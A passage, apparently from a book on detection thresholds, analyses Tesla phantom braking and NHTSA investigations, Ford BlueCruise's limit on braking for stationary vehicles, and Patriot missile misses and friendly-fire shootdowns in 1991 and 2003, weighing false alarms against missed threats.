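A few months after the change, Tesla cars had a short outbreak of false emergency braking, caused by a software fault rather than a badly chosen threshold. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company sent a new software version late on October 23, 2021, to owners who were testing Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. The recall covered 11,728 cars.

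The new version interrupted communication between two computer chips when a car woke from a standby mode that kept one of them asleep. The neural networks that processed video on that chip then ran less consistently. The software sometimes calculated negative velocities for nearby vehicles, and the car sounded false collision warnings or made emergency stops when there was no emergency.

Owners began to report this on Sunday morning, and within hours Tesla stopped the update from reaching more cars. On some of the affected cars, it restored older software, switched off collision warning and AEB, or did both. By evening its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a correction, and on Monday morning they began to install it and switch the two functions back on. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

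Switching off AEB is equivalent to raising its threshold so high that no evidence can reach it. This stops false alarms, but the system then misses every real emergency, so switching it off was not clearly the right choice. Suppose that AEB prevents one crash per car every 20 years (an invented rate that is probably too high). It would then prevent about 1.6 crashes a day among 11,728 cars. Counting only the 39 reported false stops, switching AEB off for a day would be justified only if a crash it prevents is less than about 24 times as bad as a false emergency stop. The true number of false stops may have been much higher, since not every owner reports one and Tesla acted quickly, and a higher number would strengthen the case for switching off. Returning a car to older software was better in either case, because it removed the fault and kept the protection.

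### NHTSA's investigation of phantom braking

Complaints about sudden braking rose after the recall, and many came from owners whose cars had never received the faulty software. The Washington Post counted 107 complaints in three months, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months. On February 16, 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates vehicle safety defects, opened preliminary evaluation PE22002. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the opening document, cites 354 complaints over nine months about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The agency estimated that 416,000 such cars were on the road.

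NHTSA closed the case more than four years later, on June 29, 2026, without requiring Tesla to do anything. Its closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), puts the number of cars at 695,000 and the complaints to the agency at 1,182. Tesla had received another 25,731 reports. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents, and it identified no collisions. (The two documents disagree on how many complaints the agency had when it opened the case. The closing one gives 314.)

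Drivers typically said their cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

That range covers very different events. A loss of 10 mph over three seconds is a deceleration of about 1.5 m/s², which few passengers would call an emergency. A loss of 20 mph in one second is about 9 m/s², above the 7 m/s² limit in Uber's software. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (July 2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for the peak and average deceleration in 148 clips that an earlier analysis had classed as false-positive slowdowns. The closing document gives no results for these clips, so the public knows the severity of the braking mainly from drivers' descriptions.

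The danger also depends on how closely the next vehicle follows. Suppose a Tesla at 70 mph loses 20 mph in one second and the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The gap shrinks by about 9 meters before that driver brakes, and the cars are then closing at 9 meters per second. A driver two seconds behind starts with a gap of 63 meters and has plenty of room, but a driver half a second behind starts with 16 meters and has less than 7 left. NHTSA found that the slowing had not reduced the distance to following vehicles enough to cause a collision. The absence of identified crashes in about 25,900 reports is good evidence that a typical event was not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the hardest braking in the heaviest traffic, which may have made up only a small part of the reports.

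NHTSA treated this braking as separate from AEB because it happened only when the driver was using cruise control, Autopilot (Tesla's combination of cruise control and automatic steering) or FSD, and because AEB interventions come with a visible and audible warning. The Washington Post had attributed most of the events to false alarms from collision warning and AEB, and NHTSA's own 2024 letter had defined the alleged defect more broadly, to include false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. The agency's judgment that the hazard was low therefore applies only to slowing under driver assistance and does not address how often AEB in the same cars braked falsely.

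NHTSA closed the case, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers." It added that the closure did not rule out a safety defect and that it could act again.

### Why complaint counts are not false-alarm rates

A false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless situations in which the car could have braked or, as a rough substitute, by the miles it drove with the system on. NHTSA published neither of these divisors for Tesla. In its 2024 letter, the agency asked for each car's total mileage but not for the miles driven with cruise control or Autopilot engaged.

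The rate of phantom braking depends heavily on two unknown numbers, the miles driven with the system on and the share of incidents that owners reported. If each of the 695,000 cars drove 5,000 miles a year with the system on for four years, the 25,900 reported incidents would amount to one every 540,000 miles. If owners reported only one incident in a hundred, the true rate would be one every 5,400 miles, which a frequent user might notice about once a year. One owner told The Washington Post that his family experienced the braking every day.

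The reports may also come from a small group of cars. The closing document gives a count of 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers without further explanation. If all the reports came from these cars, about one car in 200 was involved, with an average of seven reports each. These cars could have been faulty, or their drivers may often have used roads with strong shadows and many oncoming trucks.

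Publicity affects the number of complaints. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with the October recall, the opening of its own investigation and press coverage. NHTSA's *2021 Tesla Model 3 Complaint* (2021), listed in the document that opened the investigation, is a report of an older problem prompted by the recall. The owner filed it on November 2, 2021, after hearing of the recall, but dated the incident to October 1, before Tesla released the faulty software. The owner wrote that the car had braked for no reason since the day of purchase and did not have FSD. At least 70% of all the complaints to the agency arrived after it opened the investigation, which could mean that the braking continued, that more people had learned where to complain, or both.

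It is difficult to tell how much the removal of radar contributed to phantom braking. NHTSA wrote that some of the behavior in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This cautious wording is appropriate because the number of cars on the road was growing, the recall came five months after the change, and the press covered both. An owner who had also driven a 2017 Model X told The Washington Post that phantom braking was very rare in that car and constant in the camera-based one, but these were different models with different software. Tesla built cars with radar until 2021 and later switched the radar off, so it could have made a better comparison by measuring false braking in the same cars before and after. NHTSA's closing document contains no such comparison.

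In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at unexpected slowing. The number of reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. A drop this large probably reflects a real improvement, although some owners may have sold their cars, stopped using the system or given up complaining. NHTSA does not explain what the updates changed, so it is unclear whether Tesla improved the detector or only raised its threshold.

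### Ford's limit on braking for stationary vehicles

Ford made the trade-off between phantom braking and missed obstacles explicit in BlueCruise, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. At high speed, the cruise control is designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle, even if the sensors have detected it. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) states that this limit applies at or above 62 mph, while the NTSB gives 65 mph.

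According to the NTSB, Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above a certain speed. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the car should still respond to traffic that it has tracked slowing to a halt. Ford told investigators that it was worried about mistaking signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and about the effect of phantom braking on surrounding traffic. False detections are more likely at long range, where a fast car has to decide whether to brake. Ford said its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry. Its owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a system for avoiding crashes, but does not specifically mention that it ignores stationary vehicles above a certain speed.

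The reasoning is the same as for the 10,000 signs and bridges above. It is sound but incomplete, because under the decision rule the choice also depends on how bad a miss is. At 70 mph, failing to slow for a stopped car can kill people, so misses are most harmful at the speed where false alarms are most common. Ford's rule gives up the possible benefit of slowing for a stationary vehicle at high speed and leaves the emergency to AEB and the driver.

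In two fatal crashes in early 2024, neither the car nor its driver braked for a stationary vehicle. On February 24, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise in San Antonio struck a stationary Honda at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. On March 3, another Mach-E in Philadelphia struck a stationary Hyundai at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and pushed it into a stopped Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to driver distraction, with the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to the Mach-E driver's speed, impairment and probable distraction.

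The Philadelphia car recorded the last two seconds before impact. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds, the software was still tracking a car that had swerved around the stopped vehicles into the next lane. It registered the Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, about 15 meters ahead. The camera had detected no threat, and the NTSB thinks the detection probably came from the radar alone. The combined system's confidence was too low for it to request emergency braking. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds because the warning had a lower threshold than emergency braking.

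Ford's car used something close to the "both sensors" rule in the table. The strictness of that rule made little difference in this crash, because braking at 1 g for 0.4 seconds reduces speed by only about 9 mph. The late detection mattered more, and because of it, the car is unlikely to have slowed in time even without Ford's speed limit on cruise control. But the recorder stored data only on the vehicle that the software had selected as the one ahead, so the car could have detected the Hyundai earlier without any record of it.

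The limit may have mattered more in San Antonio. The road gave a clear view of the Honda from about 1,300 feet (400 meters) away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and no vehicle was directly between the two cars. The Ford recorded less data, so investigators could not tell when its sensors first detected the Honda. Ford said it would not expect the current generation of combined camera and radar systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. If so, removing the limit would have achieved little without better sensors or a lower threshold for AEB.

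Even late braking could have saved lives. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph that begins to brake hard 146 feet (45 meters) before a stationary vehicle will hit it at about 39 mph. In research the NTSB cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. At 74 mph, a car covers those 146 feet in about 1.3 seconds. A system that cannot confirm an obstacle at 160 meters might be able to confirm it at 45 meters, when braking could still greatly reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury.

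The two fatal crashes were among many reported failures to respond. When NHTSA expanded its investigation in January 2025, it had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash across BlueCruise cars and other Fords with similar systems. In four further crashes, a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle, or another stationary object, in its lane. Many drivers in the other reports said they had to brake hard because cruise control had not slowed for a vehicle ahead.

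The agency has since asked Ford for the information that was missing from the Tesla case. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) covers the total miles driven with BlueCruise engaged, the engineering justification for any speed threshold that restricts braking, and the alternatives Ford considered. With full answers, the agency could calculate a crash rate per mile and see how Ford had weighed false braking against missed obstacles. In spring 2026, Shepardson of Reuters reported that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

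Counts of misses also depend on how manufacturers learn of crashes. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes under the federal order, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. That ratio may greatly overstate any difference in danger between their cars. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, and those data were the source of 83% of its reports. Ford's data transmissions did not include whether an airbag had deployed, and the company learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum.

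### Tesla's missed vehicles in poor visibility

Tesla's cars also missed obstacles during the years when owners complained of phantom braking. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and found 467 that were relevant to its inquiry into Autopilot. In 211 of these, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency was mainly concerned with inattentive drivers, but the car had also failed to prevent each of these collisions. The 211 crashes include cars from before and after Tesla removed radar, so they cannot show whether removing it made misses more common.

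A second investigation deals with camera-only sensing more directly. In October 2024, NHTSA opened PE24031 after four crashes in which FSD was in use and sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions had reduced visibility. One of them, in November 2023, killed a pedestrian. The agency later identified nine such crashes. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, often the last stage before a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million cars and lists six more incidents for review.

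An obstacle detection threshold cannot solve the problem of glare, because a camera blinded by the sun provides little evidence about whether a vehicle is ahead. The car needs to detect when its cameras are working poorly. When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it added software that should detect reduced visibility and warn the driver to take over. NHTSA calls this software a degradation detection system.

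In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system either failed to recognize the conditions or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the preliminary stage, says the agency does not know when Tesla released the update or which cars have it. NHTSA also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to report too few crashes.

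The degradation detector has its own threshold. It has to warn drivers before the cameras are nearly blind, so that they have time to react, but drivers will find it a nuisance if it warns them whenever the sun is low. The strength of the warning also matters. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by the car website Electrek, the investigation also covers a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

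Fog and glare affect radar much less than they affect cameras. If removing radar caused both more phantom braking in sunshine and more missed vehicles in glare, Tesla made the detector worse, lowering the whole ROC curve, rather than trading one error for the other. The evidence for this is at most suggestive. NHTSA found only a partial match between the change and the phantom braking, nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not establish a rate, and nobody has published a comparison with similar cars that still use radar.

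Tesla may have studied the question itself. The same Chinese article reports that on July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent the company 24 requests for information, with answers due by August 12. One concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates from the Chinese as "radar saves us," and the agency asked for the related messages, test records and underlying data. If those records include false braking and missed vehicles with the radar on and off, they would allow a direct test of Musk's claim that the cars were better without it.

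## How Patriot missed a missile in 1991 and shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot has made both kinds of error in combat. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a software fault kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from firing at an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. These false alarms had several causes, including a very broad definition of one kind of threat.

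### From radar search to launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station where two soldiers sit at screens, and a set of launchers. Several batteries make up a battalion, whose command center coordinates them. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of Congress, and MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describe most of the steps that lead to a launch:

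1. The radar scans the sky with pulses and detects an object that reflects them.
2. If the object resembles the kind of target that the crew has told the system to intercept, the computer predicts where it will appear next. It then processes only the radar returns from that small region, called the range gate. A second detection there confirms the target.
3. From repeated detections, the computer calculates the object's altitude, speed and path and assigns it a type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's transmissions).
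4. The battery sends an IFF challenge, and silence counts toward classifying the object as hostile.
5. The crew's screens show a symbol for the object's type. The operators can call up more data, such as its speed.
6. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

The PAC-3, the newest interceptor used in 2003, destroys a missile by hitting it directly. Near the end of its flight, it has to detect the target again with its own radar.

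According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted the rules for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. A low threshold made sense for Safeguard, because few friendly objects fly at that height and a single missed missile could destroy a city. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Engineers had moved the rules to a setting with a different base rate, as clinics did with the HIV tests they took over from blood banks.

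When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to control each step of an engagement.

### The range gate at Dhahran

Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph, and to run for only a few hours before moving to another site. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in one place and ran for days. The Scuds they faced flew at about 3,750 mph, or 1.7 kilometers per second, so even a small timing error would cause a large error in distance.

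The computer predicted a Scud's next position from its velocity and the time of the last detection. Its clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Each conversion therefore came out slightly too low, and the error grew with the count. GAO calculated the effect:

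| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The 20% figure comes from data Israeli forces recorded on their own Patriots. Army officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. The other percentages extend the Israeli figure in proportion. They imply a gate about 275 meters long, so a shift of half that length leaves the missile at the edge. The distances in the table also imply a missile somewhat faster than 3,750 mph. At exactly that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 meters, still far more than half the gate's length.

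GAO does not explain why the error didn't cancel out. If the computer's times for the last detection and the prediction had been equally slow, the interval between them would have been almost exactly right.

Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The radar's first, wide search did not depend on the range gate, so it could still detect the missile. But the computer then searched nearly 700 meters from the missile's true position, found nothing to confirm the detection, and never treated the missile as a target. Uber's software also failed to connect a new observation with earlier ones, in its case because it was designed to discard the earlier ones whenever an object's label changed.

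The size of a range gate is a kind of threshold. Enlarging the gate loses fewer real targets when predictions are poor, but lets in more unrelated returns. The clock error moved the gate to an empty part of the sky without changing its size. Stray returns could enter it about as easily as before, so in ROC terms the battery's hit rate fell toward zero while its false-alarm rate stayed roughly the same. Tesla's faulty update of October 2021 was a similar case in the opposite direction, since it caused false alarms without making the cars any better at detecting hazards.

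People made choices about the fault once they knew of it. The Army's Patriot office received the Israeli data on February 11, two weeks before the attack, and released corrected software on February 16. On February 21, it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose targets. They had not used the Israeli data to calculate the limit, although the arithmetic is simple. If running for 8 hours shifts the gate by 20%, running for 20 hours shifts it by 50%.

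Restarting the computer reset the clock to zero and took at most 90 seconds. A crew that restarted every eight hours would have been without its radar picture for four and a half minutes a day, or 0.3% of the time. The small risk of missing a Scud during a restart would have been far better than running the battery for more than 20 hours, after which it could not track any Scud.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it arrived in Saudi Arabia on February 24. Both dates can be right if the software then took two days to reach Dhahran.

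The correction would have allowed Alpha Battery to fire, but it might not have saved the barracks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the Army first claimed to have intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted and later reduced the claim to 24 destroyed warheads. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied video of 28 engagements and found no destroyed warhead in any of them. A congressional inquiry found good evidence for between zero and four successes. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the arguments at length. If the critics are right, most of Patriot's misses in 1991 came after launch, and no change to a detection threshold could have prevented them.

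### Tornado ZG710

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003 (still March 22 in Britain), a Patriot missile hit Tornado ZG710 at 17,938 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq and descending toward Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a British board of inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The track met all the classification criteria, and the crew fired in self-defense, as the rules of engagement allowed.

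The criteria were very broad because their programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. ZG710's flight path met these criteria as the aircraft began its descent. The board concluded that the criteria "should have been much tauter" and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

If Patriot's criteria cover every missile on the world market, any flight path that one of those missiles could follow looks suspicious. But if none of Iraq's missiles descended like a Tornado approaching its base, that path was evidence against an attack. Matching the criteria to Iraq's weapons could therefore have reduced false alarms without causing more misses, as long as the intelligence about those weapons was correct. If Iraq had secretly bought another type, a battery with narrow criteria might have failed to recognize it. The ministry's summary gives neither the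 criteria nor a list of Iraq's missiles, so outsiders can't judge how much narrower the criteria could safely have been.

The battery may also have had useful evidence from before the descent. In the approximate timeline in McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), the battery detected ZG710 when the aircraft returned to Kuwaiti airspace and classified it as a missile only once it began to descend. An object that flies like an aircraft before descending is less likely to be a missile than one that has been diving since the radar first detected it. Neither account explains how much of the earlier path the software used.

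The missing IFF reply was the strongest evidence for the classification. Patriot could send an encrypted challenge, Mode 4, or an unencrypted one, Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board found that ZG710's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. The battery's Mode 4 was working, and a Mode 4 reply from the aircraft would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

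Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor because it increased the probability of the accident. Even so, the codes might not have saved this aircraft, because a second challenge adds much protection only if it fails for different reasons from the first, and a power failure could have disabled both modes at once.

A data link to other units could have given the crew another kind of evidence without requiring them to accept more risk from real missiles. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no data link and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. They could not see the wider airspace. The board thought that with a better picture they would have been more likely to recognize ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not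 working.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. An aircraft approaching a runway must eventually turn or level off, while a missile homing in on a radar keeps flying toward it. Patriot could have used the next few readings to help tell the two apart.

In Tempe, delay had the opposite effect. The one-second wait used most of the 1.2 seconds left before impact and removed the last chance to brake effectively. A ten-second wait in Kuwait would have used only a sixth of the time available. Delay is worthwhile when the new evidence is likely to change the decision and enough time will remain to act on it, and neither condition held in Tempe.

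How long the crew could have waited is somewhat uncertain. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the decision time for the Tornado as less than 10 seconds. This figure and the one-minute figure may measure different periods, for example from the first symbol or from the unanswered challenge, but neither source defines its starting point. The crew could have paused to check if they had a minute, but with under 10 seconds they would have needed a rule or a display that prompted the check immediately. The ministry's summary also doesn't give the latest point at which they could have fired and still stopped a real missile.

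American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation by US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British board agreed on both points but also criticized the rules. The transponder failure put this aircraft at risk that night, and the broad criteria and permissive firing rules meant that this one failure was nearly enough to destroy it.

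### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to add a human check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

This arrangement failed on April 2, 2003, near Karbala in central Iraq, where Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to an aircraft carrier. A false track of a ballistic missile appeared, and the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Two PAC-3 missiles hit White's aircraft and killed him.

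The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which relays Central Command's summary, instead says the command center ordered two missiles launched. The difference matters for the design. If the officer meant to fire, the extra step worked mechanically and he made the wrong decision. If he did not, the order triggered a launch when it was supposed to start the second look.

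Central Command's summary also shows how agreement between units can mislead, since each report made the other units more confident. One battery reported a missile, and the command center designated the track as one. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target.

Agreement between the two batteries, like agreement between two sensors on one car, is strong confirmation only if their errors are independent. The batteries had the same kind of radar and software and watched the same airspace, so they were quite likely to make the same error.

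Sources disagree about what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook the jet for a missile but did not explain why. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a missile track where there was no object, and that when the interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar, it found the F/A-18 instead. Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that nearby batteries had picked up each other's signals, and that the system had then linked the resulting false targets to real aircraft.

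If the system misclassified a real aircraft, checking its measured speed might have exposed the mistake. But if interference created the track, the measured speed could have matched a missile's, and the check might have made the crew more confident that it was a missile. They would then have needed evidence from a different kind of sensor, or a list of friendly flights in the area.

Before the invasion, false missile tracks repeatedly appeared on a Patriot battalion's screens, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report by a journalist who had accompanied the battalion. On one occasion, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's maker, burst into the operations center shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers said they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. An internal Army report found that a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, but that Patriot units supporting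 the Marines in Kuwait never learned of this.

Riggs bases his account of April 2 partly on unnamed sources. They told him the track looked more credible than earlier ghost tracks, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo Battery's position. The crew could have called up the target's flight data, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked it.

About 100 miles farther south, Alpha Battery of the same battalion (not the Alpha Battery that had been at Dhahran) had more time. The second F/A-18 had also turned into a missile symbol on its screens, and the battery had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the campaign, because two batteries with the same equipment saw similar false evidence within a short time. The account rests on Riggs's sources.

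On March 24, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile and disabled the radar without injuring anyone. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former chief weapons tester, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi missile site, and that he did the right thing.

The pilot's shot was therefore a false alarm about which side the radar belonged to, but a reasonable response to the danger he was in. He had fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot, and two days earlier a Patriot crew had fired at a friendly aircraft that they mistook for such a missile. Each side's mistakes gave the other more reason to shoot early. A pilot who has heard that Patriots are hitting friendly aircraft, for example, has good cause to fear a radar lock.

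### Two false alarms in 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a short summary of its classified study of Patriot in the 2003 war. The coalition had deployed up to 62 fire units, 40 of them American. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

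During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile, and estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many opportunities, even very unlikely failures could cause fratricide.

In 2003, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, a false-alarm rate of about one per 20,000 sorties. But American batteries carried out only 11 engagements, so 18% of their engagements were false alarms. Hawley reports that the Army's air-defense commander found the 18% rate unacceptable and asked for an investigation. The two rates differ so much because, as on the road, harmless cases vastly outnumbered real threats.

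Suppose each sortie and each missile counts as one case, and the two errors are equally bad. At this base rate, the decision rule is then to fire only when the likelihood ratio L exceeds about 4,600. A missile that hits a crowded camp could kill far more people than the shootdown of a friendly aircraft, so suppose instead that a miss is 50 times as bad. The required L then falls to about 90. If one friendly aircraft in 50 fails to answer an IFF challenge (an invented rate) and enemy missiles never answer, silence alone gives an L of 50, which is still too low to justify firing.

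The base rate was probably even lower for anti-radiation missiles. Aircraft usually carry them, and the Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not have known how the rest of the war would go, but commanders who expected to control the sky could have built that expectation into the criteria.

The board found three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and airborne radar planes did not reliably share and match their data, so a battery could be "very much alone." The Army also trained Patriot crews to trust the software and ran the system largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks.

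The third criticism is that the threshold was chosen for the wrong base rate. In a mass attack by ballistic missiles, most fast tracks may be hostile and crews must act quickly. With nine missiles in 30 days, the crews usually had much less reason to hurry, though a crew facing a single track could not be sure that it wasn't the start of a larger attack.

The batteries also applied a filter that worked well. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, they deliberately held fire on six other Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were predicted to land. Letting a missile fall on empty ground does almost no harm, so under the decision rule even certainty about its identity does not justify a shot.

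### The cruise missiles Patriot missed

The nine successes were against ballistic missiles, but Iraq also had cruise missiles. *Patriots* (2003), a Military.com article, cites Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington. She found that Patriot could not handle the cruise missiles, and pointed to two Seersuckers, a type that flew low to the ground. She also noted that the ballistic missiles Patriot did hit were slower and easier targets than the Scuds of 1991.

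Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides anything low and far away. Under normal atmospheric conditions, a radar antenna 5 meters above flat ground can detect an object at a height of 30 meters only within about 32 kilometers. A missile flying at 280 meters per second would cover that in less than two minutes. The same radar would have a line of sight to an aircraft at the Tornado's altitude from about 310 kilometers. These heights and speeds are illustrative, but they show why a high-flying friendly aircraft can be much easier to detect than a low-flying enemy missile.

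Lowering the detection threshold does not help if the earth hides a missile from the radar, because the radar receives no signal from the missile. A higher antenna, a radar looking down from an aircraft, or a data link to another radar would help. Hills and buildings make the problem worse, and echoes from the ground can hide the missile even when it is within range.

Patriot's assigned role may also have contributed. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It was also allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no air-defense role. Cruise missiles fly much like aircraft and do not follow the steep path of a ballistic missile. A crew could therefore miss one because the radar never detected it, the software classified it as an aircraft, or nobody had told the battery to look for it. The accounts of the Seersucker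 attacks are not detailed enough to choose among these explanations.

The Defense Science Board's summary doesn't mention the cruise missiles. Its statement that the attacking ballistic missiles caused no damage or loss of life doesn't contradict Samson's criticism, because that statement covers only the targets Patriot had orders to engage. Hit rates depend on which threats the evaluator includes, and false-alarm rates similarly depend on the choice of harmless cases.

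### Changes after the fratricides

The first changes, which included putting the launchers on standby, raised the threshold at the last stage of the chain, permission to fire. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force denied Patriot units any authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that they could then engage only with specific approval from the Air Force, which often takes too long to get against a ballistic missile. In his view, the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

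No more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot fired no more shots in the campaign. The new rule therefore produced no false alarms or misses, but no real attack tested it. If a missile had arrived, the weeks without fratricide could have ended in a much larger loss. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

Requiring Air Force approval to fire could also give the battery better information, because Air Force controllers may know which friendly aircraft are nearby. If controllers could have matched tracks like the Tornado's to flight plans within a few seconds, the battery could have fired at friendly aircraft less often without firing at enemies less often. If controllers respond too slowly, the requirement only makes the battery fire less often at both.

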